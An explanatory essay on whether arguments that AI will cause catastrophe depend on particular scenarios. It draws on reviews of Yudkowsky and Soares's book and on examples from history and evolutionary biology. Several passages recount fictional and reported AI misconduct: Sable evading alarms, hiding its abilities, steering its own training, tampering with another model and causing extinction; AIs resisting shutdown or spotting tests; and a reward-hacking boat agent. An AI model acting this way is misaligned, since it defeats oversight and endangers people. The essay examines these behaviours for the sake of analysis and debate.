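# Do arguments that AI will end in catastrophe depend on any particular story of how it happens?

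## The dispute over stories of AI catastrophe

Some researchers and writers believe that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. To explain why, they often tell a story in which a company builds a certain AI system, certain events follow, and people end up dead or powerless. Such a story is a scenario, a specific sequence of events leading from the present to an outcome. The endpoint is the outcome itself, described without saying how it comes about. People who study the risks of AI disagree about how much the case for the endpoint depends on the scenario. The disagreement tends to surface when a critic points to a step in the story that seems far-fetched and the author answers that the story was only an example.

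Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about AI for most of its existence, and Soares is its president. One of the book's three parts is a story in which an AI, Sable, brings about human extinction. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025), Scott Alexander objected to a new "parallel scaling" technique, introduced near the start of the story, that makes Sable much smarter when it runs on more chips. Alexander knew of nothing like it. People with more moderate fears expect many competing AI systems to improve over years, but the technique produces a single system that becomes dangerous all at once. Alexander wrote that if Yudkowsky and Soares think the technique is likely, it is their real disagreement with everyone else and they should have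 defended it at length. If they don't, he saw no reason to include it except to rig the story.

The authors give a general answer to objections like this in *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website. They write that they picked their setup because it was plausible and easy to write. Every detail is another chance for a story to be wrong, but they say theirs only illustrates how the abstract arguments in the first part of the book fit together, and their case rests on those arguments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his own *Book Review*, gave Alexander two replies: that the argument doesn't depend on most of the details, and that signs of parallel scaling had appeared since the story was written, for instance in Google DeepMind's Deep Think. These replies are in tension, because the appearance of parallel scaling can support the argument only if that detail matters, in which case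 its turning out false should have counted against the argument.

Alexander takes the danger seriously. He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe somewhere below 25 percent and calls the book impressive. The dispute is therefore partly about how dangerous AI is and partly about what a story contributes to an argument.

### Endpoints that differ

Yudkowsky and Soares define a superintelligence as an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, quotes this definition in his review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide mental work into predicting the world and steering it towards a chosen outcome, and their definition does not require consciousness. Similarly, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini write in *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (2024) that the wider debate concerns whether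 a system is very good at tasks that help it gain power, regardless of whether it has anything like human feelings or desires.

A misaligned AI is one whose goals or behaviour differ from what its makers intended in ways that matter. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system trained on a boat-racing video game. Its designers rewarded it for scoring points, which seemed a reasonable stand-in for winning, and it learned to steer in circles and collect points indefinitely. This behaviour was harmless, but the worry is that the same gap between reward and intention could arise in a system that people can no longer correct.

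Writers use several terms for what such a system might do to us, and they often switch between them. In a takeover, AI systems gain so much power that humans cannot stop or overrule them. Extinction means that no humans are left. Permanent disempowerment means that people may well survive but never regain a say over their future. A takeover disempowers people at least while it lasts, but it need not cause extinction, since an AI in control might leave people alive. Extinction can also happen without a takeover. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which malicious people use an AI to design a deadly pathogen, and the AI does exactly what its users ask. People can also lose power without anyone seizing it. Alexander mentions the possibility that humanity gradually fades into the background, as kings and nobles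 did.

Academics use "existential risk" and "catastrophic risk" in different ways, so the terms alone don't settle which of these an argument is about. Bales and colleagues count threats to human autonomy and potential as catastrophic, along with threats to human existence. Swoboda and colleagues note that philosophers have also counted the permanent collapse of civilisation and inescapable dystopias as existential risks, but they propose keeping the term mainly for extinction, because most of the current discussion is about extinction.

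How much an author has to prove depends on which outcome they predict. Adler reduces the book's thesis to three claims: a superintelligence built with today's techniques would end up with goals nobody intended, it could achieve those goals best without thriving humans around, and it would be capable of killing everyone. Someone who doubts only the second claim can still expect a takeover, and many people hold roughly this view. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), reports wide agreement among AI safety advocates that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, and more controversy over whether extinction would follow. An author who says that "it all ends the same way" should therefore specify which ending they mean, since the claim could be sound for loss of control but shaky for extinction.

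### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares defend their use of a story by distinguishing hard calls from easy calls. A hard call is a prediction that small differences in the world could overturn. Their examples are when superintelligence will arrive, whether today's language models will lead to it, and how it would defeat us. An easy call is a prediction about where things will end up regardless of such differences. Adler illustrates this with an ice cube in a cup of water, which will melt although nobody can predict how the molecules will move, and with the chess program Stockfish, which will beat you although you can't predict its moves.

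The introduction to their online notes on the story, *Resources for Part II*, explains why the scenario is not a prediction. Each choice the authors made may look plausible alone, but after relatively few choices the whole path becomes very unlikely. Suppose a story has ten turning points, and each has a four-in-five chance of going the way the author wrote it, given the earlier ones. The chance of the whole story is then about 11 percent. The endpoint can still be likely, but only if most of the remaining 89 percent of the probability is on paths that also lead there. The authors believe this is the case, writing that "when almost all pathways have the same endpoint, that endpoint is predictable."

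Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares sketch a few other ways their story could begin. A breakthrough in long-term memory or in learning from less data might produce a new kind of AI. Progress might instead stall, leading people to declare the bubble over, until someone finds the missing algorithm a decade later. Or there might never be a breakthrough. AI would spread through the economy while people patched its misbehaviour, until, on an ordinary day, AI systems acting together became able to shut humans out of decisions. In a passage that Max Harms quotes in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares also say they could have written about thousands of superhuman machines instead of one.

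The stories vary a fair amount in dates, technology and numbers, but in all of them AI ends up strong enough to win and has aims that leave humans out. A sceptic is most likely to dispute these two claims, and changing the other details can't test them. The authors recognise this. They invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which all goes well, and they predict that it will need an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. They refer readers back to the chapters of argument for the reasons.

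The easy call is also conditional, since it predicts what happens if someone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding. A treaty or a long technical stall that kept anyone from building one would not make it wrong. Mowshowitz thinks the best objection to a scenario like theirs is that superintelligence may not arise, which disputes only whether the condition will be met. The overall chance of catastrophe depends on both how likely someone is to build such a superintelligence and how likely catastrophe is if they do.

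The comparison with ice and chess is open to some doubt because people have seen ice melt and Stockfish beat human players many times, but nobody has seen a superintelligence arise. The claim that its consequences are easy to predict therefore rests on an argument about causes, which the reader still has to judge.

Yudkowsky and Soares would probably agree, since they warn against forecasting by counting stories. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, another page of their online notes, they imagine somebody who predicts that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Someone could fill one book with stories that lead to this outcome and another with stories that don't, but comparing the two books would be worthless as a forecast. They doubt the prediction because so narrow an outcome won't come about unless whatever forces dominate the world are aiming for it.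 They think a good future for humans under a superintelligence is narrow in the same way. This is hard to reconcile with their remark elsewhere that a hundred stories of ruin might be more convincing than one, unless "convincing" describes the effect on readers and not the strength of the evidence.

### Three questions in one

Asking whether the scenario is necessary can mean asking whether events must unfold this way, whether the argument uses the scenario as a premise, or whether a reader needs the scenario to understand the danger or believe in it. Someone could consistently answer no to the first two questions and yes to the third.

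Nobody in this exchange thinks events must unfold as a story describes. Holden Karnofsky likewise wrote of a scenario on his blog Cold Takes that he had made it concrete on purpose, so its details were very unlikely to match the future. But authors take some of their details more seriously than others. In the list of answers about the Sable story, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the ending as their "actual best guess" about what is physically possible, and they say they included only one AI as smart as Sable partly for realism. They made Sable's expansion in the middle of the story slow because a faster one, though entirely possible in their view, would have felt less plausible to readers. Objecting that the middle is too slow therefore doesn't challenge their beliefs the way objecting to the ending would.

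Bales and colleagues give a version of the argument that doesn't use a scenario as a premise. In this version, AI systems would seek power because resources and survival are useful for a wide variety of goals. They might get it by being far more capable than people, by existing in vast numbers of copies, or by receiving it from humans who find them useful. That would be catastrophic because they might compete with us for resources and disempower us to prevent interference. People might still deploy such systems because competition might push companies and governments to hurry, and a system might appear safe until its release. One can doubt any of these claims, but none of them depends on a particular sequence of events.

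Several critics of the book also argue without referring to its story. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), already accepted that a superintelligence could defeat us, largely from experience as the parent of a five-year-old whose schemes never work. Piper objects that the book barely defends another assumption, that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals beyond that. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) also criticizes the thesis rather than the story.

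Collier has a point that details matter, though, because a story can contain a premise of the argument. The detail Collier has in mind is fast takeoff, the rapid jump of AI from below human ability to far above it. Collier argues that without some such jump, people would get more than one try at alignment and could learn from their failures, so the book's authors would have no right to their certainty. Harms went through a summary of the book point by point and concluded that most of the points do not need an intelligence explosion. He added that the authors deliberately wrote about an AI that can't improve itself much until after humans have lost. He compared alignment to deflecting an asteroid when we can only try once, since we can learn plenty from earlier spaceflight but still get only one attempt.

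Harms has the stronger argument on whether the danger survives slow progress. But he also grants that a long period with weaker systems could improve our skill at alignment, and that concession makes near-certainty of extinction harder to defend. Mowshowitz inserts "probably" into the book's title, so his position depends much less on the speed of takeoff than that of an author who leaves the word out.

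There is little evidence about what readers need beyond the reactions of reviewers. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that the first two parts, including the story, were the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience, though he was not persuaded of the thesis. So a story can help people understand an argument without making them accept it. Alexander thought this one might even put people off, since each dramatic twist gives them another chance to decide that the whole thing sounds crazy. These reviewers had been thinking about AI for years, so their reactions are weak evidence of how the newcomers the book was meant to reach would respond.

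Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their story largely to ring true to those newcomers. They expect the real future to be full of details that nobody would accept in fiction, much as a listener in 1925 would have struggled with an accurate account of social media, so they call their story more plausible and thus less realistic. If they are right, whether a scenario rings true or sounds like science fiction is poor evidence of how likely it is.

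### Two opposing worries

People who write scenarios worry that a reader will find one silly part and use it to dismiss every danger from AI. Mowshowitz thinks any scenario carries this risk. The inference is a bad one. Even if parallel scaling, a technique in the Sable story, were pure fantasy, the four answers in Bales and colleagues would be exactly as good or bad as before. The makers of the video series AI in Context retold the story without the technique. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that their Sable resembles a scaled-up version of current language models and runs as many separate copies. They wanted to show that a risky scenario needs no major breakthrough in design.

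The retelling answers the complaint that the story can't get started without a convenient invention, but it doesn't show that the new path is as likely to end badly as the old one. One online commenter, in *Why do I think the story involves a lot of discontinuity*, drew this distinction well. The commenter found the book's story unrealistically abrupt and did not conclude that a smoother course would be safe, but thought it would reduce the risk substantially.

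Critics have the opposite worry, that an author can say "it is only an example" about every detail. The author can answer an objection to the new technique by starting the story another way, and an objection to the lone AI by supposing there are thousands. Each answer may be fair, but if no objection touches anything the author needs, the reader can't find out what the argument depends on. Collier calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". Its authors argue that AI will have alien values partly because developers now grow AI systems through training rather than designing them by hand. But Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he expected people to design them by hand. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make a related charge in the title of their reply, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The fact that a conclusion has outlasted its original premises doesn't show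 whether it is robust or whether its holder has never let evidence bear on it.

An author can help critics by saying which parts of a story are hard to replace. Mowshowitz does some of this for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He says the story requires Sable's many instances to work together, Sable to gain a large lead over other AIs, and humans to fail to coordinate a response in time. He concedes that the scenario would look different if Sable had similarly capable rivals, although he expects competition between superintelligences to go badly for humans too. Yudkowsky and Soares also think the story would end the same way with thousands of AIs instead of one. Alexander's moderates, who expect many competing systems and years of gradual improvement, think having many AIs would give people a real chance to avoid that ending.

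## When many paths lead to one outcome

Long before anyone asked this about AI, historians and biologists were arguing about whether large outcomes had to happen, and their work helps to make the claim precise. The usual word for the idea that things could easily have gone otherwise is "contingency", but Ballinger (2008), in *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences*, found eight uses of the word, including chance, free will, unpredictability and plain dependence on something else. Some of these uses conflict, since several writers treat contingency as a kind of chance, while another insists that it is neither randomness nor accident.

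In *Historical contingency*, the philosopher Ben-Menahem (1997) proposed that an outcome is more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions, and more necessary the less sensitive it is. This definition suits arguments about endpoints. Suppose we could run a stretch of history many times from slightly different starting points. If the runs ended in very different places, the outcome we got was contingent, but if nearly all of them ended in the same place, it was close to necessary, even if no two runs went through the same events.

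An outcome is convergent if most of the relevant possible paths lead to it, so changing the details rarely changes the outcome. It is contingent if small changes, whether at the start or along the way, would often have prevented it.

Whether many paths lead to one outcome has almost nothing to do with whether the laws of nature fix the future. *Nature and history* (Bouterse, 2016) draws possible histories as lines running from left to right, with the gap between two lines showing how much the two worlds differ. Lines fork only in an indeterministic world, where the branches can meet again later, but even in a deterministic world neighbouring lines can spread apart or draw together. So it's consistent to believe that everything in 1914 had a sufficient cause and also that a very slightly different 1914 would have stayed at peace. And although nobody can foresee the steps by which AI will develop,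 those steps could lead to one outcome or to many.

Whether an outcome is convergent also depends on which alternatives count as "relevant." Bouterse counts an alternative as historically possible if our knowledge of the situation doesn't rule it out. Archduke Franz Ferdinand could have survived the attack in Sarajevo, since people do survive such attacks, but Julius Caesar could not have worn a watch. An outcome can be convergent across one range of alternatives and contingent across a wider one. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that almost all pathways end in extinction, for instance, covers only pathways where somebody builds a superintelligence.

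### Explaining an endpoint without its path

In many species, parents produce about as many sons as daughters. In 1930, the biologist Ronald Fisher explained this without tracing any population's ancestry.

In a species where every animal has one father and one mother, the males of a generation have exactly as many offspring in total as the females. If 20 males and 80 females produce 160 young, the average male has eight offspring and the average female has two. A parent with ten sons can therefore expect 80 grandchildren, and a parent with ten daughters only 20. If a tendency to have sons is heritable, it will spread, and males will become more common. In general, with M males, F females and N young, a son can be expected to produce N/M grandchildren and a daughter N/F. A son therefore produces F/M times as many as a daughter, which is more when males are scarcer and fewer when females are.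 Selection favours the rarer sex until the numbers are equal and the advantage disappears.

Hamilton (1967) noted that this result holds whether or not males have several mates. It also holds if one sex dies younger, as long as the deaths are unrelated to the genes that influence the sex ratio. Strictly speaking, the total effort that parents spend on each sex is what balances, so if a son took twice as much effort to raise as a daughter, we'd expect half as many sons. The result doesn't hold for some parasitic wasps, which mate in small groups where brothers compete for the same females. An extra son then adds few grandchildren, and these species produce far more females than males.

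Sober's *Equilibrium explanation* (1983) uses Fisher's argument as its model of how to explain an event without identifying the particular history behind it. Such an explanation shows that a wide range of starting points would have led to the same state. Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* sets out Sober's distinctions between equilibria. A system reaches a global equilibrium from almost any starting point, with a few exceptions such as a population with no females left. It reaches a local equilibrium only from within some range, and the narrower the range, the more an explanation has to specify about where the system began. Some equilibria are unstable, like a pencil balanced on its tip, so the slightest disturbance moves the system away from them.

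Sober thought that such explanations leave us ignorant, in one natural sense, of the event's cause. Pendergraft replies that they are still causal, since they describe the constraints on the system and what must be present or absent for it to settle. Fisher could ignore the path because he had a mechanism that corrects deviations from the outcome. Anyone who says that the path to an AI catastrophe doesn't matter needs a similar mechanism, and has to say over what range it operates.

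The philosopher Sterelny, in *Explanatory pluralism in evolutionary biology*, draws a related distinction between two kinds of explanation. One follows the actual sequence of events, while the other cites a robust process that would have produced the same outcome by other means if those events had gone differently. He argues that a higher-level explanation can preserve information that a more detailed one loses about what would have happened otherwise.

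The First World War can be explained by the actual sequence of events or by a robust process. Harley (2014), in *History lessons*, recounts the sequence at Sarajevo, where the assassination nearly failed. One conspirator lost his nerve on seeing a policeman, another felt sorry for the Archduke's wife, and a third threw a bomb that bounced off the car. Gavrilo Princip got his shot because the driver later took a wrong turn and stalled while reversing, a few feet from him. The robust process would include German militarisation, the rivalry of the great powers and mobilisation plans that generals could hardly stop once begun. On that view, some other crisis would have started the war if this one hadn't.

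Both explanations can be true of what happened, but only the robust one implies what would have followed if the driver had known the way. More detail about the driver wouldn't settle that question, and we can't rerun 1914 to check. Harley points out that even after the assassination, war came only through a long chain of diplomatic accidents and blunders, which is some evidence against the view that Europe was bound to fight. He contrasts an "inertial" past, which small events can barely deflect, with a "chaotic" one, in which they change everything, and concludes that which one applies depends on the situation.

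### Replaying the tape

Unlike historians, biologists can rerun some of the history they study. The idea goes back to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who proposed "replaying life's tape" in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. He thought that if we could wind evolution back and run it again, we would not get anything like the living world we know, and wrote "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again." His evidence, as *Improbable Destinies* in the London Review of Books recounts, came from fossils of bizarre early animals, including one with five eyes and a claw-tipped hose on its head. These body plans later vanished, largely by chance in Gould's view.

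Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, drew the opposite conclusion from the many cases in which unrelated species independently evolved the same features. He wrote that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". According to Ruse's (2004) review of his book *Life's Solution*, Conway Morris thought this was because only a limited set of ways of living work, and selection constantly pushes organisms towards the vacant ones, so something will occupy each of them sooner or later, probably many times. He believed that if humans had not evolved, something very similar would have.

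Gould lamented that nobody could do the experiment. Richard Lenski had in fact begun a small version of it the year before the book came out. In 1988 he started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestral clone and put them in identical flasks, with a little glucose for food. Every day someone in the laboratory moves one percent of each population to a fresh flask, and every 500 generations or so they freeze a living sample. The populations had passed 65,000 generations when Blount, Lenski and Losos, in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, reviewed the results. How repeatable evolution looks in this experiment depends on which result we ask about:

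| What evolved | In how many of the twelve populations |
|---|---|
| Much higher fitness, faster growth and larger cells | All twelve |
| Beneficial mutations in the same genes | Some or all, depending on the gene |
| The same change in the DNA sequence within those genes | Rarely more than one |
| A much higher mutation rate | Six |
| The ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen | One |

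The last row, growth on citrate, is the famous one. Citrate had been in the flasks from the start because it helps the bacteria take up iron. *E. coli* normally can't feed on it when oxygen is present, and biologists partly define the species by this inability. After more than 31,000 generations, one population acquired the ability, and its numbers rose several-fold. The other eleven kept living in the same broth without feeding on the citrate, which was most of the food in it.

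That population might simply have been lucky, if the trait needed a single very rare mutation that could have occurred in any flask at any time. Or earlier mutations might have made the final step possible. Zachary Blount tested these explanations by reviving frozen bacteria from different points in the population's past, restarting evolution from each point repeatedly, and checking whether citrate use evolved again (*Replaying Evolution*, American Scientist, 2017). If the trait had needed only luck, it should have been about as likely to reappear from early samples as from late ones. Over nearly three years and more than 40 trillion cells, it reappeared 17 times, always in replays that began from generation 20,000 or later.

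So the trait depended on the population's history. Some of the bacteria had specialized in eating acetate, a waste product that other cells leaked, and this happened to change their metabolism in ways that made citrate useful to them. Without the last of these changes, the ability to take up citrate would have harmed them. Once a weak version of the trait existed, any mutation that improved it was an advantage, and selection quickly accumulated such mutations. The outcome was therefore contingent for 31,000 generations and then close to inevitable.

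In another experiment, populations with different histories converged on similar fitness. After the twelve populations had evolved for 2,000 generations, a team led by Michael Travisano took a clone from each, founded three new populations from each clone, and fed them maltose instead of glucose. Their fitness on maltose differed widely at first because of their earlier evolution, but most of the difference disappeared within 1,000 generations.

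Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies of this kind, covering 17 species. In most of them, populations that evolved under the same conditions tended to resemble each other most in overall fitness, less in their physical traits, and least in their genes. Selection was also less able to overcome past differences the longer the populations had been apart and the more their environments had differed. These results count against Gould's strongest claims, but they come mostly from microbes in very simple environments over a tiny fraction of the history of life, so we can't infer from them whether humans were inevitable.

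### Describing the outcome

Whether an outcome counts as convergent depends heavily on how coarsely we describe it. All twelve populations of bacteria adapted to their flasks, but only one evolved to eat citrate. Lewis (2018), in *How fragile was history?*, argues that the same holds for human history. Particular empires and world wars look fragile, but the broad sequence from hunting and gathering to farming to industry looks fairly robust. Similarly, a major European war in the early twentieth century was more likely than one that began in August 1914 with the alliances we know.

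If every path to outcome A is also a path to a broader outcome B, then B is at least as probable as A. An author can therefore make more paths lead to an outcome by defining it more vaguely. That isn't a fault in itself, but an argument for a broad outcome, such as loss of control, doesn't establish a narrower one, such as extinction. Similarly, someone who knew only that all twelve populations of bacteria had become fitter would have missed the most important result of the experiment.

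A list of similar outcomes can also mislead because the outcomes may share a single origin. The Caribbean islands have many species of small lizards called anoles. On each of the largest islands, some anoles run along the ground on long legs while others cling to twigs with short ones, and the twig lizards of different islands look strikingly alike. These similar forms evolved separately, rather than evolving once and then spreading. Jonathan Losos and his colleagues showed this in 1998 by working out the family tree, in which a twig lizard's closest relatives are usually the other kinds of anole on its own island.

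Even so, this isn't evidence that other kinds of lizards would have done the same. According to American Scientist, the first anoles to arrive already had legs that selection could easily lengthen and toe pads it could easily widen. The repetition partly reflects this shared starting point. Creatures with less in common often solve the same problem differently. Woodpeckers dig grubs out of dead wood with their beaks, while the aye-aye, a lemur with the same diet, uses its teeth and a long thin finger. We also can't tell how often convergence happens from a list of similarities unless someone has counted the cases in which it didn't happen.

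A collection of stories about AI is open to the same doubts. Twenty stories may all end in extinction because some real cause pushes events that way, or because the people who wrote them share an assumption, as the anoles share an ancestor. We can't tell which from the shared ending alone.

### All paths, most paths, or enough paths

People who say that many paths lead to catastrophe could mean at least three things: that all paths do, that most do, or just that enough do for the danger to matter. Each can be read as a claim about p, the total probability of the paths that end in catastrophe, given that someone builds the kind of AI in question. On the first reading p is 1, and on the second it is above one half. On the third, p is above a threshold that depends on how bad the outcome is. For human extinction, many people would set that threshold at a few percent or lower.

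The number of stories is no guide to p, because anyone with some patience can split one path into fifty by varying the dates.

A single counterexample refutes only the claim that all paths lead to catastrophe. Suppose a critic describes a believable future in which people build a superintelligence and live happily with it, and this future, with all its minor variations, has a probability of 3 percent. The probability of catastrophe could still be as high as 97 percent, so the claim that most paths lead to catastrophe could still be true. To refute that claim, the critic needs a family of good futures that together carry at least half of the probability, which usually means finding a cause that makes things go well across many different circumstances. To refute the weaker claim that enough paths lead to catastrophe to matter, the critic needs good futures that carry nearly all of the probability.

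The bacteria are another example. Once one of the twelve populations began to eat citrate, it was false that populations in these flasks never do, though it is still true that most don't. If citrate-eating bacteria had been deadly, one population in twelve would have been enough to worry about.

Yudkowsky and Soares come close to claiming that all paths lead to catastrophe, so they are right to invite readers to write a story in which things go well. Alexander, who puts the chance of catastrophe below 25 percent, claims only that enough paths lead there to matter. He already thinks events will probably avoid that outcome, so an argument that paths don't converge on it wouldn't weaken his position. His view requires only that the danger not depend on a single fragile story.

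Both sides can switch between these claims without noticing. A pessimist might defend near-certainty by describing several plausible routes to disaster, which supports "enough" but gives little support to "most". An optimist might find one decent way to avoid disaster and feel that the whole danger has gone.

### Ice cubes and chess programs

We can predict the endpoint in both of Yudkowsky and Soares's comparisons, the melting ice and the game against Stockfish, because we know particular things about ice and chess. How much comparable knowledge do we have about AI?

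A 20-gram ice cube at its melting point will melt in 200 grams of water at 80 degrees Celsius, whatever the individual molecules do. Melting it takes about 6,700 joules of heat, which the water can supply by cooling 8 degrees. If we instead put 200 grams of ice and 20 grams of the hot water in a well-insulated cup, most of the ice stays frozen, because the water has only enough heat to melt about 20 grams. The molecules' paths are as hard to predict in one cup as in the other, but we can predict both outcomes from a law we have tested countless times, along with two weights and a temperature that anyone can measure.

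Physicists also have an accepted definition of "almost all". They can count the possible arrangements of the molecules, and at these temperatures the ice has melted in the overwhelming majority of them. Nobody has a comparable way to count or weigh the possible futures of AI. Someone who says that almost all of them end in extinction is relying on their own judgement about which futures are likely, and a sceptic disputes that judgement.

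Chess is closer to the AI case because the opponent can respond to whatever we try. Chess players have ratings based on their past results, and under the standard formula a player rated d points above the opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game. That is about 0.91 points for a gap of 400 and about 0.99 for a gap of 800. The chess program Stockfish is further ahead of an ordinary player than that, and a clever plan doesn't help, because a stronger player copes with clever plans too.

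The prediction also relies on facts about chess that are so obvious they are easy to overlook. Stockfish's programmers built it to win. The two sides begin with equal forces, and a beginner will beat Stockfish if we remove enough of its pieces before the start. The game ends only in a win or a draw, and the two sides can't both get what they want.

A superintelligence is by definition more skilled than humans, but that doesn't mean it would oppose us, which is the part Kelsey Piper doubts, or that the two sides would start out equal, as they do in chess. Humans begin with the power stations, the factories and the armies, so a better comparison may be a brilliant player who has very few pieces. This doesn't necessarily favour humans, since the real world has no rulebook, and an AI could gain pieces in ways that chess forbids, for example by being so useful that people hand them over. Handicap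 games let us measure how far skill can make up for a weak position in chess, but we can only estimate this for an AI that doesn't exist yet.

The chess comparison is therefore good support for the claim that if a far more capable AI were working against us and had enough resources, our failure to imagine how it would win shouldn't reassure us much. Whether it would work against us needs a separate argument. The leading candidate is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. The ice cube comparison supports less, because it shows only that an endpoint can be predictable when its path isn't, which few critics would deny.

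### What makes a history fragile

If some histories converge and others don't, it would help to know in advance which kind we are in. In *Contingency and History*, Sterelny (2016) compares several contrasting cases from the human past to find out what separates them. He identifies the rise of command-and-control institutions as an important source of contingency, and population-level processes structured by relatively stable institutions as an important source of robustness.

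An army or a centralised state lets one person's decision direct thousands of others, so a ruler's bad temper or a misread telegram can change what a whole country does. When millions of people make their own choices under similar conditions, the unusual choices mostly cancel out. Birth rates, for example, have fallen in country after country as people became richer, and no single couple could have changed that. In the summer of 1914, the rivalry between the powers involved whole societies and had built up over decades, but a handful of monarchs, ministers and generals decided whether to mobilise. That's a reason to think the war would have been much easier to avert than the rivalry.

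AI development is a similar mixture. Many companies and researchers in several countries are trying to make more capable systems, and customers tend to choose whichever works best. If one company dropped out, the others would probably carry on. But the decision to release a particular system, or to shut one down after a worrying test, can rest with a few executives or officials. So the pressure towards more powerful AI may be robust while the way people handle the most dangerous moments remains fragile. One person's reckless order could cause a disaster that wouldn't happen on most paths, or their refusal could prevent one that looked likely. That makes it harder for both optimists and pessimists to justify being nearly certain.

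AI systems could fall on either side of Sterelny's line. Thousands of systems built in different ways by different developers would behave somewhat like a population, and one system's peculiarities would matter little. A million copies of the same system would be more like an army under one commander, since they would all have the same flaws, and an accident in training could determine how all of them behaved.

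## What a scenario is meant to show

An objection to a story about the future can be correct but irrelevant, because people tell such stories for different reasons. Suppose an engineer tells a town council about a storm that arrives on a high spring tide, breaks the river wall beside the school and floods the hospital before anyone can move the patients. The engineer may be forecasting that events will go roughly like this. If the council believes that the hospital can't flood, the engineer may want to show that it can. The engineer may also be setting a lower bound on the danger, by arguing that even a storm no worse than the one in 1953 would be enough. If the council already has separate reports on the tides, the wall and the ambulances, the engineer may be using the story to check whether they fit together when everything happens on one night. Or the councillors may accept all the reports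 but have never pictured the water coming in, and the engineer wants to make the danger vivid.

What counts as a flaw depends on which of these the engineer is doing:

| What the story is for | A flaw | Not a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting events | The storm comes and the wall holds | A detail that the engineer had labelled a guess turns out wrong |
| Showing that an outcome is possible | The hospital stands above any level the river can reach | The sequence of events is very unlikely |
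| Setting a lower bound | A storm like the one in 1953 would not reach the hospital | The next big storm will do its damage in some other way |
| Checking that claims fit together | The hospital floods only because of a burst dam that no report mentions | Events probably won't happen in this order |
| Making a danger vivid | Residents come away afraid of the wrong thing | The street names are wrong |

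Most stories about AI do several of these jobs at once, and a detail that is harmless for one can be fatal for another.

### The Sable story

In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, a company called Galvanic trains the AI Sable with a new method and has it work on hard math problems for sixteen hours on 200,000 chips. In passages that AI in Context quotes, they calculate that this takes over a trillion steps of thought, and that a person thinking one English word per step would need about 14,000 years. Galvanic has trained its AIs not to escape, using half a dozen techniques that all worked on earlier models. But Sable reasons mostly in strings of numbers rather than words, and its way of thinking changes so much that a technique that should raise an alarm doesn't.

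Sable solves some of the problems in a way that influences its own further training. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture still unproven when the book came out, but it holds back to avoid attention. Later, copies of Sable break into Galvanic to tamper with a smaller model the company is making from Sable, and Sable builds a specialised version of itself for biomedicine. A pandemic spreads in several waves, and eventually no humans are left.

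In their online notes to Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares briefly explain several choices they made in the story. They made Galvanic, the fictional AI company, fairly careful so that its AI, Sable, would face a challenge. They still didn't make it careful enough, partly because they think that's realistic. Sable's strange preferences illustrate their claim that training can produce aims nobody intended. On another page of the book's site, they say they set the story close to the present because a later setting would have been harder to write, not because they are sure events will move that fast.

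On the same page, they say that the case rests on the arguments in Part I of the book and that the story only connects them. They also note that some people find the danger more real when they imagine a particular path. So the story mainly serves to check that the claims fit together and to make them vivid, and it seems fair to judge it by how well it does both.

Some of the Sable scenario illustrates the argument for danger well. Part of that argument is that a safeguard can work on weaker systems and then fail on a stronger one, which is hard to picture in the abstract. The silent alarm is a concrete example. It fails because Sable has thought for longer and differently than any earlier model, so the failure follows from the general claim, without any extra bad luck.

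Scott Alexander objects to parallel scaling, the invented technique that makes Sable smarter when it runs on more chips. This is a good objection if the story is meant to show that what the authors have argued for is enough to produce a disaster. If the disaster follows only once they add an assumption they haven't argued for, such as parallel scaling, they haven't shown that. The objection would carry much less weight if they only wanted to show that such a disaster is possible.

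They list alternative openings, with a breakthrough in memory, a long stall or no breakthrough at all, which shows that they don't think parallel scaling is necessary. But each opening is only a few sentences long and stops at about the moment when AI becomes able to win, so it has too little detail to check. In the gradual version, people spend years patching AI systems that misbehave, and a reader would want to know why that practice doesn't make them better at noticing trouble than Galvanic was.

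The AI in Context video, made by staff at the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, does present a different version. It had forty minutes for both the story and the book's main arguments. For simplicity, it leaves out Sable's humanlike long-term memory, its long list of maths problems and the later waves of the pandemic. Other changes were meant to bring Sable closer to existing AI. Besides running as separate copies, the video's Sable reasons in words and retrains itself directly instead of subtly steering the company's training.

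These replacements create new problems. If Sable reasons in words, the company can read its reasoning, so the video can't use the book's explanation for the silent alarm and needs another. An AI that retrains itself also needs access to its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a company could refuse that access. The retelling assumes less new technology than the book, but probably more carelessness by the company.

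Under the heading "How Realistic Is the Sable Story?", 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists research on separate elements of the plot, such as AI systems that resist shutdown in experiments or seem to recognise that someone is testing them. This is decent evidence that the elements exist in a weaker form, but it can't show whether they would combine in one system at a strength that people couldn't handle.

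### AI 2027 as a forecast

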